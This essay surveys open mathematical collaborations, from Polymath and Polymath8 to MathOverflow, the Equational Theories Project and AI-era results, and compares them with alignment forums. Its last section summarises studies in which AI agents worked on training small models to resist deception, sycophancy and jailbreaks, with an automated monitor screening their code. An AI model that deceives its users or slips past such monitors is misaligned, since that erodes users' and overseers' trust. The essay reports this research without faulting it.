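On 10 March, less than six weeks after the start, he announced that the problem was probably solved. The proof covered boards of every size and used a different approach from the one he had proposed. The group posted a paper on arXiv that October under the name D.H.J. Polymath, whose initials come from the theorem, and the *Annals of Mathematics* later published it.

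### Counting the participants

Reports of the project's size disagree because people counted different things. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who had set up the project's wiki and whose talk had prompted Gowers's first post, counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments in seven weeks on Gowers's and Terence Tao's blogs (*The Polymath project*, 2009). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) gives 800 "substantive comments" with 170,000 words, or about 210 words each, which is rather more than the single thought Gowers had asked for. The comment numbers don't show the total, because each new discussion post began at a new multiple of 100.

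Rehmeyer reports that 27 people commented. Nielsen found 23 people with notable contributions on the wiki's timeline, which he considered a rough guide. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010) credits six professional mathematicians with most of the work. These figures are compatible, since about two dozen people contributed something and about six carried on once a promising approach emerged. Gowers had expected dozens and ended up with a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

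Boris Bukh, then at Cambridge, made important early contributions but stopped after a few days because the project was taking a lot of his time and he felt he was duplicating other people's efforts. To keep contributing, he would have had to follow an argument that grew by more than twenty comments a day.

A few people also wrote much of the work on alignment foundations. Karma and the Alignment Forum's membership rules may not explain this, because Polymath had neither and its contributions were at least as concentrated. The comparison is limited, since it sets one six-week project against years of posts, but it suggests that a few people end up doing most of the work on difficult theory even when anyone can take part.

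### Studies of the comments

Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, read the project's comments several months later to see how people had adapted a blog for research. The study was qualitative, and some comments had been edited or removed by then.

Gowers's blog listed comments in order of arrival. Participants soon started labelling separate lines of discussion, numbering comments so that others could cite them, and moving some of the work to new posts. In late February, after a poll, Gowers let people reply directly beneath a comment. By then the project was past its halfway point, so the change can't explain the early progress, and there is no comparison to show whether it helped in the last two weeks.

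Nielsen had thought a flat list of comments would be too restrictive, but after the first week he wrote that it had worked much better than he expected. It sometimes made the discussion hard to follow, but it also kept the group from splitting up. Threads risk splitting a group, which the studies of news sites did not measure because Guardian readers were not working together on a proof.

The blog had no votes either. Barany concluded that Gowers and Tao largely solved the problem of finding good ideas by constantly commenting on which ones looked promising. One weakness is that a group led by two Fields medallists will tend to follow them, and one participant complained good-humouredly about how hard it was to keep up with the pair. But everyone could read their reasons, whereas a strong vote on LessWrong comes without any.

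The format also favoured people who already read mathematical blogs. Barany had mathematical training and had visited Tao's blog before, but heard of the project only in July, four months after it succeeded. Ideas that were hard to explain in a comment were also at a disadvantage. The software often garbled formulas when typesetting them, and ordinary participants could not edit their comments to fix the errors. When one participant typed 48 followed by a bracket, a smiling face in sunglasses appeared. LessWrong's mathematicians had similar trouble in 2018, but they could complain to a developer.

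In *The polymath project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur used data analysis and visualisation and found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential. They also thought that leadership mattered a great deal. According to Aron's *How to build the global mathematics brain* (2011), their suggestions included ranking comments by importance and letting users vote on them, which LessWrong was already doing.

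A later study gives some reason to doubt that votes would have helped. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The program did better using features of the comment itself than using the discussion before it or the reactions after it. It did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics, who did not find the task easy. This evidence is indirect because replies are not votes, but it suggests that the immediate response to a comment is a poor guide to its importance.

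Kloumann and colleagues also compared the research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which participants solved Olympiad problems. Activity was considerably more concentrated in the research projects. Both used the same kind of blog and shared many participants, so the difficulty of the problems probably explains much of the difference.

### A number to lower

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, announced that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Zhang had not tried to make his bound small, and other mathematicians began lowering it within weeks. Tao organised the effort as Polymath8.

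The work came in three stages that people could improve separately. The first was to estimate how evenly primes are spread among the possible remainders when they are divided by many different numbers. The second used this estimate to find a number *k* such that every admissible pattern of *k* whole numbers, shifted along the number line, contains at least two primes infinitely often. A pattern is admissible if no prime is certain to divide one of its members. For example, *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 6 is admissible, but *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 4 is not, because 3 always divides one of its members. The third stage was to find the narrowest admissible pattern with *k* members, whose width is the bound on the gap.

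| Date | Result | *k* | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath8, first phase | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath8, second phase | 50 | 246 |

Someone who knew little about the first stage could still run a computer search for narrower patterns, and anyone could check the result. Everybody could also see at a glance, from a single number, whether the project was making progress, whereas O'Donnell and Bukh had no such number in 2009.

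But Maynard, a postdoctoral researcher, found his method on his own. (Tao had reached a similar one independently at about the same time.) Maynard's method lowered the bound to 600, further than the combined work of the project's first phase had, and did not need Zhang's difficult estimate. Maynard then joined the project, which lowered the bound to 246. The group was very good at improving existing methods, but the new methods for this problem came from Zhang and Maynard, each working alone, which is a reason for caution in crediting forums with new ideas.

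Tao, quoted in *Strength in numbers* (2014), considered Polymath a valid way of doing research that worked for some problems and could react quickly to events like Zhang's proof, but he said it had not been "a game-changer".

### Projects that stalled

Most of the later projects achieved less. By early 2010 a couple had stopped because the participants had run out of ideas, as Rehmeyer says most mathematical projects do. Barany thought the projects that survived were those whose organisers and contributors both stayed active. Tao expected the method to suit famous conjectures badly, because experts already know which approaches fail and a crowd would mostly rediscover them. Kittur told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the original success was "a bit of a perfect storm", at a time when people happened to be experimenting with new ways of working online.

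Polymath5 shows that a stalled project can still be useful. It tackled a problem of Paul Erdős about endless sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step, such as 3, one can keep a running total of every third term. Erdős conjectured that no sequence can keep these totals within a fixed limit for every step. Participants began in January 2010 with computer experiments, and found sequences of more than 1,100 terms whose totals all stayed between −2 and 2. They also reduced the conjecture to a question about sequences in which the term at position *ab* is the product of the terms at *a* and *b*, but then got stuck.

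In September 2015 a reader commented on Tao's blog that his latest work seemed related to the Erdős discrepancy problem. Tao was sceptical at first but solved the problem that month, starting from Polymath5's reduction. A private group that failed in 2010 might have left him nothing to start from. The closest parallel on LessWrong is Nesov's idea of not updating, which was scattered across comments until Dai developed it into a theory, though that took months rather than years.

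Open projects also let some unlikely people contribute. Jason Dyer, a schoolteacher in Arizona, was among the first three people to reply to Gowers in 2009. Later projects received what Gowers called genuinely useful contributions from a priest and from a mathematics graduate working in computing. According to Prospect's *Go figure*, the slower pace of written exchange gave less established participants confidence. Shah had found this slowness the main drawback of comment threads, but he was already an established researcher talking to a colleague.

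### Smaller questions and automatic checks

MathOverflow, which opened in autumn 2009, avoids much of the burden of keeping up by organizing discussion around single questions. Someone stuck on one step of a proof asks about that step, and an expert may need only ten minutes to answer. Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut studied how contributors worked together on these "micro-problems" and found that they reached solutions in several ways, including by improving an answer step by step.

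MathOverflow users earn 10 reputation points when someone votes for their answer and 15 when the person who asked accepts it. Points bring permissions, such as voting at 15 points and commenting on other people's posts at 50. Unlike karma on LessWrong, they don't give a vote more weight, so a famous geometer's vote on an answer in logic counts the same as anyone else's. MathOverflow also closes questions that invite open-ended discussion. "Does this theorem need completeness?" would be welcome, but "Will a capable agent have complete preferences?" would probably be closed within the day. Much of the coherence dispute was about the second kind of question.

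Tao's Equational Theories Project, which began in September 2024, went furthest in dividing a problem into small pieces. It studied algebraic laws, such as *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, about a single operation ◇ that combines two elements into a third. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times, and tried to determine whether each one implies each of the others. This gave 4,694 × 4,693, or about 22 million, questions.

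A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. Let *x* ◇ *y* be the winning move when *x* is played against *y* in rock, paper, scissors, or the shared move if they tie. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the law above holds. But (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors = paper ◇ scissors = scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) = rock ◇ scissors = rock. The law above therefore does not imply the associative law, (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z* = *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*).

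Contributors submitted their proofs and counterexamples in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Many came from conventional theorem-proving programs that could settle thousands of implications at a time. Contributors settled nearly all the implications within weeks, and finished the last and hardest in April 2025. About 37% of the implications were true.

Because Lean checked the proofs, Tao did not have to decide which strangers to trust. The Alignment Forum's administrators limited membership largely because they had no easy way to tell good work from bad. Hase waited months for a judgement on his literature review. A computer could have checked a formal proof in seconds, but no proof checker could have assessed a review.

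Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems site, begun in 2023, instead tracks which problems are still open. It lists more than 1,100 of Erdős's problems, each with references and a place for comments. In October 2025 an OpenAI employee announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that the model had found solutions in existing papers. He had marked the problems open because he did not know of a solution, and someone keeping such a list can do little better when the literature is so scattered. The searches were still useful because they corrected the list.

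### Open collaboration after the AI proofs of 2026

AI was soon helping to resolve open problems as well as searching the literature. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By djbinder's count, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the analysis did not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding them.

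Gowers wanted many people to work on a problem so that someone would quickly notice when an idea was going to fail. A company can now run many AI agents on the same problem in private, without waiting for volunteers, which removes much of the original reason for a Polymath. djbinder ranks the solved problems among the most discussed in mathematics, the kind Tao thought unsuitable for a crowd.

Stating problems precisely, finding out whether they are already solved, and explaining proofs that a computer has certified probably matter more than before. An open site is well suited to these tasks because they need knowledge spread over many people and little of the work requires a breakthrough. Bloom's list was already doing the first two before this change.

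The record of failed attempts could get lost. Gowers thought Polymath might be the first full account of how a serious research problem was solved, "complete with false starts, dead ends". A company that releases only a finished proof gives later researchers nothing like Polymath5's abandoned reduction. AI agents log their failed attempts as they work, so it would be easy to do better by publishing the logs.

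### Four conditions, and alignment problems that meet them

The successful collaborations in mathematics shared conditions that have little to do with software. Each had a fixed problem and an agreed test of success. The later ones also found ways to divide the work, and most had some arrangement for sharing credit.

| Collaboration | Fixed problem | Test of success | Work in pieces | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
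| First Polymath | Yes | A proof | Only partly | Group name |
| Polymath8 | Yes | A lower bound, with proof | Yes, by stage | Group name |
| MathOverflow | One per question | Usually a proof or reference | Yes, by question | Individual points |
| Equational Theories Project | Yes | Lean accepts the proof | Yes, millions | Joint paper |
| LessWrong and Alignment Forum | Occasionally | Often disputed | Sometimes | Individual posts and karma |

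Having a fixed problem seems to matter most. The first Polymath project used a plain blog with no votes, no membership and, for the first three weeks, no threads, and it still proved a theorem. LessWrong had better discussion software from the start, but its participants had to work out what the question was as well as how to answer it. Gowers's group also had the advantage of working on a theorem known to be true since 1991, while alignment researchers can't be sure that a satisfactory theory of embedded agents exists.

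Some alignment problems come close to the mathematical pattern. Whether programs that read each other's code can safely cooperate was a fixed question that a proof settled. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge also had a fixed problem and a fairly clear test, since a proposal failed if the organisers found a counterexample. But the work did not divide well among entrants, because they submitted whole proposals and individual prizes gave them little reason to pool ideas.

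In 2025 the Alignment Research Center published a conjecture that would suit a Polymath better. It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. There are 2<sup>2*n*</sup> inputs that end in *n* zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup> chance of giving an output that also does, so one expects 2<sup>*n*</sup> such cases. A circuit with none would be an enormous coincidence, unless something in its structure explains it. The center conjectured that a fast program could check such explanations. The program would accept some short explanation for every circuit with no such case, but for at least 99% of random circuits it would accept nothing. The center hopes eventually to find explanations of this sort for the behaviour of neural networks. Complexity theorists can work on the conjecture without sharing anybody's views about AI, which would also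 help with the insularity that outsiders complain of.

Problems like this are too narrow a basis for judging the forums. Decision theory needed years of informal argument before anyone could write down a theory to test, so a Polymath project on the subject in 2006 would have had nothing to prove. Alignment researchers can fairly be criticized, though, for seldom opening a project with a stated goal, a list of subproblems and a public tally of progress once a question was precise enough.

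The two systems of credit are harder to compare. Polymath's group name avoids arguments about the order of authors, and the comments show who contributed what. Tao thought this public record also made plagiarism difficult. But publishing as "D.H.J. Polymath" does little for a young mathematician who needs a job, and most of the core group already had one. Forum karma is at least attached to the participant's name. Neither system would have kept Nesov's name in later summaries of updateless decision theory.

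### A forum for automated researchers

The clearest alignment counterpart to Polymath8 used AI agents as participants. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents ran experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

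The later *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults in small language models, including deception and *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the leaderboard and a shared literature survey, choose a method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any result. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and a separate program scored it. The result and code then went onto the forum for other agents to build on.

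This arrangement meets the first three conditions almost perfectly, and no participant needs credit. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which those researchers had proposed any, though each researcher got one attempt and the agents got roughly 150. However, the work is experimental and the agents had benchmarks to aim at. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to judge, which includes most of agent foundations.

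The researchers did not compare different forum designs, but they did run the sycophancy task once without the forum and leaderboard. The agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when they had both. Another run, without internet access but with a survey prepared in advance, reached 29.4%, which is about as far above 23.3% as 17.1% is below it. Each of these results comes from a single run, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results varied by more than these differences, so the experiment can't establish that the forum helped.

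The earlier team tried three ways of sharing findings during development: a keyword search, a search tool for agents, and a full copy of all findings in each agent's workspace. The full copy worked best, apparently because agents came across results they would not have thought to search for. The comparison was informal, and Wen and colleagues give no figures for it.

Agents in both studies converged on similar ideas. In one test, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human proposal for making models resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The agents' methods were at first more varied than those of a team that shared one proposal, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, nearly all the teams' methods were of one kind. Wen and colleagues had more success assigning each agent a broad direction,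 which kept the ideas varied and raised the final score. A leaderboard could plausibly cause such convergence, much as Dai's respondent feared that karma would pull him towards average taste. Models trained on the same literature might also converge without seeing one another's scores, and neither paper reports a test that distinguishes these explanations.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could start many identical teams on the same problem and give some a ranked leaderboard, some an unranked list and some no scores at all. This has never been possible on human forums, because the same people can't join LessWrong for the first time under three different voting systems. Chen and colleagues report that running the models costs about $4 an hour for each agent, so a five-agent team working for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of renting the computers used for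 training.
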